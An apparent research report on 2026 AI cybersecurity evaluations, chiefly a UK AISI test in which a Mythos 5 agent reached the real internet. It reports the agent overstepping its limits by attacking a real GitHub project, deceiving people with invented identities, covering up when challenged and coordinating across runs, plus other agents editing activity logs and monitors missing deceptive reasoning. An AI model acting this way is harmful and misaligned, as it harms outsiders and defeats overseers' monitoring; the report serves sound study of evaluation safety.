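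*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) states that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. AISI writes that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The hacking tests, in which the models had dangerous skills and no classifiers, therefore had looser network rules than AISI's other evaluations.

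When two organizations share a test, it can be unclear whether access is permitted or merely possible. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the connection in the Irregular cases was also there for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The developers' own accounts instead describe a misconfiguration. At AISI, a single organization chose the connection, ran the test and monitored the network, so a misunderstanding between organizations can't explain what happened.

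### What the agents did

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, about one in five of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The other five models took none. Most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, were not involved in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 found the project by searching GitHub for ones that matched the theme of the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve its change. It also contacted people directly and tried to influence their AI coding assistants. When someone challenged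 the code in public, the agent covered up what it had done and considered continuing under a new identity.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment meant for such files. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that some of the actions had limited real effects. It also acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. None of AISI's own controls stopped the attack before it reached its target.

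Obstacles on outside websites may have mattered more than the model's restraint. When Mythos 5 held back from attacking in scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues later simulated, the main reason it gave was a practical difficulty, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. An evaluator that connects a model like Mythos 5 to the internet therefore relies on the defenses of outside websites, whose operators don't know about the test.

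AISI considered the deception of real people new. It noted that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents had involved it, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The outside investigators of the OpenAI case later found a few minor instances of such deception, but none as persistent as in AISI's test.

Agents in separate runs also began to cooperate, which AISI had not expected. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. The Record adds that one agent wrote rules for the others and asked them to share any solutions.

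OpenAI's agents had cooperated in much the same way through the package mirror, but OpenAI could remove the mirror. AISI's agents used a public website, and separate sandboxes can't isolate runs that can all write to the same site. The cooperation also makes the figure of 10 runs harder to interpret, because one run could influence the next.

### Three days before the alert

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. AISI responded much better than OpenAI did on July 19, when five and a half hours passed before anyone began to stop the tests.

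But the behavior had started on Saturday, July 25, and nobody noticed it until Tuesday. The alert also involved some luck, because AISI was monitoring for suspicious traffic in general and had no way to recognize that an agent was deceiving a stranger. The agents were allowed online, so one that reached GitHub over an ordinary connection would probably have looked much like one downloading a tool.

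An earlier warning appeared in the transcript of the worst run, in which a smaller model was summarizing Mythos 5's reasoning. At one point the smaller model wrote that it would not assist with plans involving deception and the takeover of accounts, then went back to summarizing. According to The Record, AISI thought this supported the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal is fairly weak evidence of that, because the smaller model may have reacted only to the subject matter. Still, a real-time monitor could easily have passed such a refusal to a person.

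AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, more than 212,000 messages in all, using automated scans and expert reading. The Record reported that it also began searching about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. The older transcripts matter because AISI had normally allowed open internet access, and its earlier tests also had no purpose-built monitor.

### The causes AISI names

AISI explains that the agent did all of this to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone. It kept looking for a way through a difficult exercise, and some of the ways it found involved real people. AISI also lists several features of its test that made this more likely.

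In a number of runs, an error in the prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the range within the rules. This probably contributed to the misbehaviour, as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had reason to expect trouble from such errors, since its paper on cheating, published the same month, described the earlier unsolvable test that had set off a security alert. Setup errors are most likely in new ranges, and one of the two ranges in the July exercise was new. AISI could have looked for these errors in trial runs without an internet connection.

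Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet." They do seem to have had a list of out-of-scope systems. In follow-up tests, Mythos 5 occasionally argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because he or she was not on the list. A list of forbidden targets can't include every stranger on the internet, so a list of permitted targets would have been much clearer.

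Better instructions would have reduced the risk but not removed it, because when Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run, Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a plain instruction not to attack.

Their study also points to Mythos 5's summaries of its own progress as a cause, one that evaluators could easily overlook. In these summaries, the model used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and parts of the real internet. It then continued from those descriptions, so a mistaken guess could become a premise for everything that followed. Järviniemi and colleagues had to correct the wording before they could run their experiments. Even then, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more and more often as it continued with the task.

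AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It thinks such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. That is probably right, but much depends on what the monitor reads. Anthropic found that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack in the Irregular test because the model's false reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. A monitor that checks whom an agent contacts and what it sends would depend less on the agent's explanation.

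An outdated judgment about risk best explains the other causes. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It had a recent reason to revisit it, because the unsanctioned behavior began four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That incident showed that models under test would attack outside organizations once they could reach them, and AISI's agents could reach them from the start. Evaluators could have taken the news as a warning about sandboxes alone, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from one.

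### How much was due to the model

AISI's design choices do not explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often than the other models in the same test. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the design from that of the model by restarting 10 models, including Mythos 5, from the summary that Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit its malicious code. They restarted each model 225 times and varied how clearly the summary stated that the maintainer was real. In 42% of all restarts, the model carried on with the attack or prepared to. Opus 5.5 never did, perhaps partly because it suspected more often that it was in an alignment test.

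The 42% figure overstates how common the behavior would be in a fresh run, because every model inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had already made. But it does show that many models will continue a harmful plan once it appears in their own notes. In the runs where models attacked, they considered harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

In August, AISI wrote that the evidence was mixed and that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how much the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. AISI also could not say how likely such behavior was in other contexts, since it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions.

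The October study only partly answered these questions, because the researchers still had to rely heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. They suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They had no access to the training process and present this only as a hypothesis.

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considered the behavior severe. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) notes that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

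### Criticism and consequences

Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies." This blunt wording correctly assigns responsibility to the organization that connected the models to the internet. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, counted the case as another example of what he calls "genie behavior." That label fits AISI's finding that the agent pursued its assigned task by means nobody wanted, but it fits the cover-up less well, because the cover-up went beyond taking an instruction too literally.

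AISI's case is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell and it published an account of its own mistakes. Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the developers' models were.

The Record asked the UK Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted law enforcement about possible offenses under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, and whether any affected parties were considering legal action. The Cabinet Office did not immediately respond. AISI had notified the GitHub users whom the model had contacted and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind.

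After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most evaluations only around the start of October, after tightening its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused some outside hacking tests and withheld its then-latest Claude model from pre-release testing in the UK, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI could not require access because it receives models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. An evaluator with a poorly secured test can therefore lose access to the models it is supposed to examine.

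AISI announced in August that it wanted METR to review the incident independently, although the two had not yet agreed on the scope. No findings had appeared by early December.

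## How cyber ranges are designed, up to Zero Energy

After the July incident, AISI ran Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, without any internet connection. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into this simulated company network in every run they completed, even though its designers had not planted a way in. Eight months earlier, the best model had needed a planted route to get through a much weaker network. Evaluators can also learn from Zero Energy how to make a test realistic without putting outsiders at risk, and how a mistake in the setup changes the meaning of a score.

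### What a range adds to a capture-the-flag task

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade because the scorer only has to compare the model's answer with the right one. But they leave out much of what makes a real network hard to attack, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk about the institute's plans. A typical task consists of a few Linux containers that are all visible to each other, so a quick scan reveals the whole network. False trails are rare, and usually nothing monitors for attacks. A pass or fail grade also gives the evaluator little information about a model that almost succeeded.

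A cyber range simulates the network of a whole organization. Its machines run several operating systems, including Windows, and firewalls divide them into separate areas. Accounts and passwords control access to each machine. A model usually has to take over one machine to reach the next, and it may have to return to an earlier one to use something it has learned since. Ghanem also wanted realistic defensive monitoring, and clues spread across the network, such as a document in one area that reveals the layout of another. He thought programs that assemble ranges automatically were bad at this, because someone has to plan the story as a whole.

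The weaknesses in a range can be planted or natural. If designers plant them, they know at least one route through the network, so they can divide that route into steps and count how many a model completes. Natural weaknesses are ones the designers overlooked, or that nobody has yet found in the software they installed. They are a better test of whether a model can discover an attack by itself, but the designers can't be sure that any exist. In either kind of range, a scorer can also check for effects, such as data leaving the network or a simulated industrial controller changing its behavior.

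AISI built its ranges from virtual machines on its own physical servers. According to Ghanem, this gave it close control over the network and let it install unpatched software fairly safely. The system that creates the simulated company therefore also helps contain the model, and a wrong setting can distort the score, give the model a way out, or do both.

Few suitable ranges existed when Ghanem spoke. Most ranges were for training people, and often demonstrated one vulnerability with little else to try. He suspected that the engineers who could build better ones were busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably good.

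### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network with an attack route deliberately built in. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it, as The Decoder reported. Nine milestones mark the main stages.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Its success rate was lower on the range partly because a long attack requires much greater reliability. A model with a 96% chance of completing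 each step would finish all 32 in only about 27% of attempts if it had one try per step. In practice, models can retry, but each detour uses time and tokens.

AISI gave the strongest models up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew. A model's score on a cyber range therefore depends partly on how many tokens the evaluator allows.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. A planned route makes it possible to measure the average number of steps completed, which is a better guide to small improvements.

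Cooling Tower is AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. The April version of Mythos Preview could not finish it because it got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. When a range's stages must be completed in order, only models that pass the early stages reach the later ones. Evaluators can avoid this by starting some runs partway through. The newer version solved the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so it must have completed the industrial part at least three times.

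Industrial ranges are also hard to base on real attacks. According to the thesis *CTI Driven Cyber Range Scenario* (2026), existing ranges concentrate on office networks and rarely draw on real attacks. The thesis proposes reconstructing an attack from intelligence reports, choosing the relevant techniques and designing the range around them. This should produce a believable attack route, but it limits the test to attacks defenders already know.

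### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy differently, to test whether models could find and exploit an attack route that nobody had put there, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, while building it. The work took five months, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The designers considered how an attacker might approach the network, and experts reviewed its security.

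GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped. All three ran without their cyber safeguards, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect the protected public versions.

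The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Press coverage concentrated on speed, with headlines such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Both headlines give the time of the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Shanklin reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer."

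The older and newer models scored similarly on single tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's result, but the two evaluators used different targets and may define "hardened" differently.

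Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. The runs therefore don't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. This gap matters because Irregular found almost no progress in evasion, with 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ghanem had said in 2025 that avoiding detection was probably the first thing he would want to check. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives the model fewer ways in but also less to search.

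*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule for combining evidence from a test environment, under which the weakest part limits the overall conclusion. By that rule, Zero Energy provides strong evidence that the models can get past well-designed controls, but almost none that they could do so unnoticed.

The result also matters for evaluators' own security. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, and two models still got through it. Evaluators who protect a test environment with similar measures can't assume those measures will stop the same models, at least if nobody is watching. A sandbox can be much simpler than a company network and so easier to defend, but supporting services such as OpenAI's package mirror reduce that advantage. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC urged organizations to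 revisit their risk assessments after the result, and evaluators have more reason than most to do so.

A range without planted weaknesses creates another security problem. AISI says that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research," in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. If a model finds a new flaw in commercial software this way, the transcript may describe an attack that also works on other organizations using that software. Evaluators then have to protect the transcript as well as contain the model.

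### What the setup error changed

AISI gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold in the network.

The models did not have to break in from outside, so the runs don't show whether they could have. The runs are still good evidence of what the models can do once inside. The comparison between models also holds if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed. The $168 cost is harder to interpret because it leaves out the first stage of the attack.

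More runs would not have solved the problem, because an error shared by every run doesn't average out. Luck is already an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would win 12 runs in a row only about once in 20 tries.

AISI wants people to read its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. This reading is fair for attacks from inside a network. But the success rate could overstate how often the models would succeed at the harder exercise AISI had meant to set, so it is not a floor for that exercise.

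The distinction matters for OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. AISI says its results support that rating. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from end to end, but part of the first stage was missing in these runs. The rating could still be right, because breaking in may be the easier part. Ghanem said AISI's ranges in 2025 assumed initial access because attackers have many ways to get it. Still, an evaluator needs to know which of the two situations it has tested. AISI will separate them in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

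The error put nobody outside the range at risk because internet access was off throughout. Even with too much access inside the simulated company, the model had no connection to a real one. At Irregular, the opposite kind of configuration mistake led to break-ins at real organizations. Designers can tolerate mistakes inside a range if the outer boundary does not depend on correct inner settings.

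### Names, public services and realistic detail

Singh and colleagues treat realism and containment as separate properties of a test environment, and argue that an environment needs to be realistic only in the respects that matter for the claim it is meant to support. To test whether a model can cross a company network, evaluators need realistic firewalls, accounts and software, but it matters much less whether the company, its employees and its suppliers seem real.

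A plausible company name makes the documents, email addresses and web domain in a range consistent, but the name may already belong to someone, as Irregular discovered. Designers can instead use domain endings such as .test and .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, though a model will probably recognize these as artificial. They can also register the domain they invent, which keeps it plausible and sends any stray traffic to the evaluator, but this does not protect the owners of similar names. In a range with no outside connection, even an exact match is harmless because the model can't reach the real domain.

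Designers face a similar choice about whether to mention public services. Real companies use GitHub and PyPI, so mentioning them makes a range more realistic, but each mention also suggests a place outside the exercise where the model could go. Mythos 5 used the real PyPI against a fictional company. Designers can put a local imitation of such a service inside the range, where the model can attack it without harming anyone. Good imitations take work to build, and they may teach a model to mistake real services for imitations, as Anthropic suspects its training tasks did.

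Realistic detail generally makes it harder for a model to tell simulated targets from real ones. Evaluators often want this realism, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. But if the isolation fails, the model may not notice that it has left the range.

How much of this realism is worth keeping depends on the purpose of the test. If evaluators are studying how a model chooses to behave, obvious signs of a simulation can ruin the result. If they only want to know whether it can break in, they could put a notice on every simulated machine and tell the model to treat any machine without one as real. The notices wouldn't make the machines easier to attack, but they might affect how hard the model tries. A model that explains away evidence as readily as Mythos 5 did could also ignore the rule, so notices can supplement isolation but can't replace it.

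### Solvability and local tools

Designers who plant a route can follow it before the test to confirm that it works. After the July incident, AISI said it would add checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route. Zero Energy has no intended route, so its designers cannot run this check. Until GPT-6 Astra succeeded, a failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's could have meant either that the model was too weak or that the network had no usable weakness. The successes showed that the network does have one, at least for models that start with the extra access.

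Removing the planted route makes the test more realistic but also riskier, because the task may then be impossible. On ExploitGym, impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for help outside their targets. Designers of a range like Zero Energy therefore have more reason than designers of a range like The Last Ones to keep the range offline and to let a model give up.

An offline range must already contain any tools the model needs. Evaluators can copy in a fixed set of tools before the run starts, which, unlike OpenAI's package mirror, requires no outside connection. But designers have to guess which tools a model will need. If they leave out something essential, they may underestimate the model or make the task impossible.

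Losing internet access may make little difference to the strongest models. Both Astra models built their own tools on Zero Energy and had little room to score higher with the internet on. A weaker model may depend more on other people's software, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less certain evidence of what it could do with a full set of tools.

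## Outside attackers who target evaluators

Evaluators have to keep outsiders from getting access to the model, even when the cyber range is offline and the model can't reach other people's systems. In March 2026, an attacker stole a login from METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and in May attackers searched METR's systems for a way in. In April, a group of unauthorized people used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. One of them reportedly had access to Anthropic's models through contract work as an evaluator.

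### What an evaluator has to steal

METR (2026) sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity. The lowest is material it has published. The second covers unpublished results on public models and the API keys for those models (passwords that programs use to call them). The third includes output from private models, reasoning that developers hide from their customers, and keys to models that are unreleased or run without their usual safeguards. The fourth is confidential business information, such as a model's architecture, its release date or a developer's internal incidents.

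The third level is probably the most valuable to someone who wants to break into computers. OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 every time on ExploitGym. A criminal with an evaluator's key to the unfiltered version wouldn't need to get around those filters, or to steal the model's weights and find hardware to run them on.

Outside attackers also have reasons to steal an evaluator's unpublished tests and findings. A leaked test loses much of its value because a developer could train a model on the answers, even by accident. Leaked findings about safeguards can do more direct harm. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who study a developer's safety classifiers learn where those filters fail, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. An evaluator that works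 with several developers may hold such material on all of them.

Gaining unauthorized access doesn't always take a skilled attacker. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks threats to remote evaluations by the attacker's resources and by how much deliberate intent each threat requires. Government espionage ranks highest on both scales, and an API key accidentally posted in public ranks lowest. METR's first incident was much closer to the bottom.

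### METR's stolen key

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had made the server reachable from the internet, but only for people who signed in through Google. A fault in the application, which an AI model had helped to write, silently turned off the sign-in check. The server stayed open for several days, and an attacker stole METR's key to a developer's public models.

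Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have revealed the attack, and the key could not have a spending limit at the time. METR's staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and meaningless error messages, which are both common when they test unreleased models at scale.

The researcher had no access to the two most sensitive levels, which limited the theft to public models. The same mistake by a colleague with a key to an unguarded model could have been far worse. METR has since clarified its rules on putting keys or data on outside machines, and it now reviews applications before researchers put them online. It also added spending alerts where it could. Its security consultant, Calif, confirmed in a separate assessment METR's finding that the attacker had compromised only the one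 key.

### The attack on METR in May

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced models. METR saw them scan its new services, try passwords and send phishing messages to its staff. They used AI agents for much of the searching. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data until it knew how far the attack had gone.

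Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug through which outsiders could reach unpublished results in a database. METR had meant to keep only non-sensitive material there, but some output from sensitive models had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same part of the viewer in passing.

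METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. To do so in May, the attackers would have had to find the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This is reasonable, but METR has since extended its logging of database queries, so its records from May may have had gaps. Still, one outsider did find the bug, and anyone who found it could have accessed the sensitive output.

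METR took the faulty part of the viewer offline early in its response, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it rebuilt its package mirror in July. METR was luckier, because the attackers never targeted that part again.

METR considered both incidents near misses. It now keeps its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public application can't expose internal data. It also shut down old infrastructure, made its credentials expire sooner and hired a security lead.

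### Unauthorized access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and offered it to about 40 companies so they could find flaws in their own software. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg based this on documents it had seen and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

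If one person's account is right, an outside contractor was involved in the unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report, describes someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The group that gained access guessed where Mythos was online from details leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group could reportedly use other unreleased Anthropic models too. Bloomberg did not name the company that had employed the contractor to evaluate models.

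Anthropic has confirmed less, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. It had found no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. These statements are consistent with the contractor story but do not establish who used the model or how. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome.

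The group reportedly avoided hacking prompts and asked for things like simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice. This suggests that the group did little harm, but the account relies on Bloomberg's source. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, but it had not done so two weeks after the announcement.

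The contractor's permission was probably too broad. Knowing where a model is should not be enough to use it. If the group got in through the contractor's account, limiting that account to the models the contractor was evaluating would have kept the group from using the model even after guessing its location.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the group's success is not evidence of that. His point about numbers applies less to evaluators, who are far fewer than those companies' employees. But an evaluator's account may give access to a version without safeguards, which would make losing the account more dangerous.

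### Protection against intruders and against the tested model

In the other 2026 cases, the model under test harmed outsiders. Some precautions work against both outside attackers and models under test. Narrow credentials limited the damage at METR, and they would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to pass files between runs that shared a login. They also limit what a model can do with a login it finds. OpenAI disclosed that in AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub login token that another developer's model had left in public.

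Separating networks also helps both to keep outside attackers out and to keep models contained. METR's transcript viewer connected the public internet to an internal database, and OpenAI's mirror connected sealed containers to the internet. Each was a weak point because it had access to both sides.

A sandbox does not stop an attacker from using a stolen API key. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the attacker can call it directly without entering the test environment. The developer can make a stolen key much less useful by accepting it only from the evaluator's network.

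Logs can reveal both a stolen key and a test that has gone wrong, if someone checks who is using the key and from where, and which addresses the test machines contact. The amount of activity is a poor guide to either problem, because METR's staff expected heavy use and Irregular's security tools flagged nearly everything its models did. Tlaie and Farrell recommend logs that nobody can alter afterward. Such logs would help against intruders and against models like OpenAI's agents, which edited some of the activity logs they could reach.

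Other measures help against only one threat. Phishing training, background checks and confidentiality agreements protect against people but have no effect on a model under test. A clear statement of scope, a solvable task and a way to give up may keep a model from misbehaving, but they do not stop a thief.

Secrecy can make a misbehaving model harder to catch. METR restricts internal access to its sensitive transcripts, which reduces the risk of leaks but also means fewer people might notice a problem in the transcripts.

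The two threats can also combine, because a model that breaks out of its sandbox can leave an opening that an outside attacker could use. The network entry points that OpenAI's agents created on July 19 might have let an outsider in, though there is no sign that anyone used them.

### Deep access and the number of places to defend

Many researchers want outside evaluators to have more access than they get now. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which evaluators can only query a model and read its output, from grey-box access to some of its internals and white-box access to all of them. They argue that deeper access would help evaluators find dangerous abilities they now miss. Evaluators also have little time with models before release. The evaluators AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

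According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators depend on developers for access and usually get black-box access for a short period. Governments have an interest in changing this. NAAIMES (2026), a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trust in advanced AI. Outside access has proved useful at Anthropic, which discovered its fourth incident through its work with METR.

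Developers generally support outside testing but want a say in the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, writes that such assessments can build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts." After the incidents at Irregular and AISI, OpenAI promised to keep working with independent evaluators and to review how it handles credentials and requests for lowered safeguards. Developers' security concerns are fair, since every evaluator brings staff, laptops and servers that the developers do not control. But developers also have commercial reasons to share little, so outsiders should not accept every refusal on security grounds at face value.

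Two arguments for deeper access are weaker than they look. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) suggests that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors try to hire them. That may be true of know-how, but an additional evaluator gives attackers a new place to steal keys, while an employee who changes jobs does not. Charnock and colleagues reason that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the risks because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But companies have mostly volunteered for limited access, which is little evidence of whether deeper access would be worth the risk.

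Black-box access can be enough for an attacker who wants to use a model for hacking, although the debate tends to treat deeper access as more dangerous. In the scheme Charnock and colleagues use, an evaluator with black-box access may still query a model that has no refusals or classifiers. They credit this level with strong security, which is right for trade secrets and weights, but a thief who gains this access has a working hacking tool. Grey-box access mainly adds information about how the model is built. White-box access does add to the danger, because it lets evaluators retrain a model to remove its refusals. A developer that limits everyone to black-box access therefore still faces the most immediate risk, which is that someone else will use the unguarded model.

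One way to reduce that risk is for evaluators to work at the developer's site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this arrangement, though they think legal and political obstacles rule out a general requirement for now. Wijk and colleagues worked this way at OpenAI, but they depended on OpenAI for transcripts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes another option, in which evaluators write their tests on a mock version of the model and the developer runs them on the real one. This keeps the real model in one place, but the evaluators have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

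Tlaie and Farrell (2025) thought the most promising technical solution was secure hardware that hides a computation even from the machine's operator, but they did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, has compared types of outside access and their security risks in a project that Google helped fund.

Giving evaluators less time would do little for security. The group that used Mythos gained access on the first day, and METR's server was open for only a few days before an attacker had the key. The developer would get better protection from a key that works for only one model, works from only one network, and expires when the test ends. Evaluators could still have the weeks they need.

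## What must be switched off to measure capability, and what need not be

An evaluator's stolen key can be dangerous because it gives access to a model without its usual safeguards. These safeguards differ in how much they interfere with measuring capability. Refusals and cyber classifiers stop a model from hacking at all, so evaluators can't measure how well it hacks with them in place. Instructions about scope, real-time monitors and network limits only restrict where the model hacks, and there is little evidence that they hide much of its ability. Limits on running time hide a great deal of ability, although evaluators rarely think of them as a safeguard.

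### Refusals and cyber classifiers

GPT-5.4 lost few tasks to refusals on ExploitGym, but newer models refuse more. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported Astra's hacking scores with the looser access it gives vetted defenders because the default version would have shown less capability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders also met high refusal rates across the leading models, and that OpenAI released a more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber for them.

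Classifiers would end most hacking tests almost immediately, since a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. Anthropic ran three versions of its released classifiers over the records of its first three incidents at Irregular. All three versions triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many from before the model reached the internet.

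Evaluators can run a classifier without affecting the score if it records its verdicts but blocks nothing, as OpenAI did in one test of Astra. But if a classifier flags nearly half the steps of a legitimate exercise, a flag is weak evidence that the model has gone outside the exercise.

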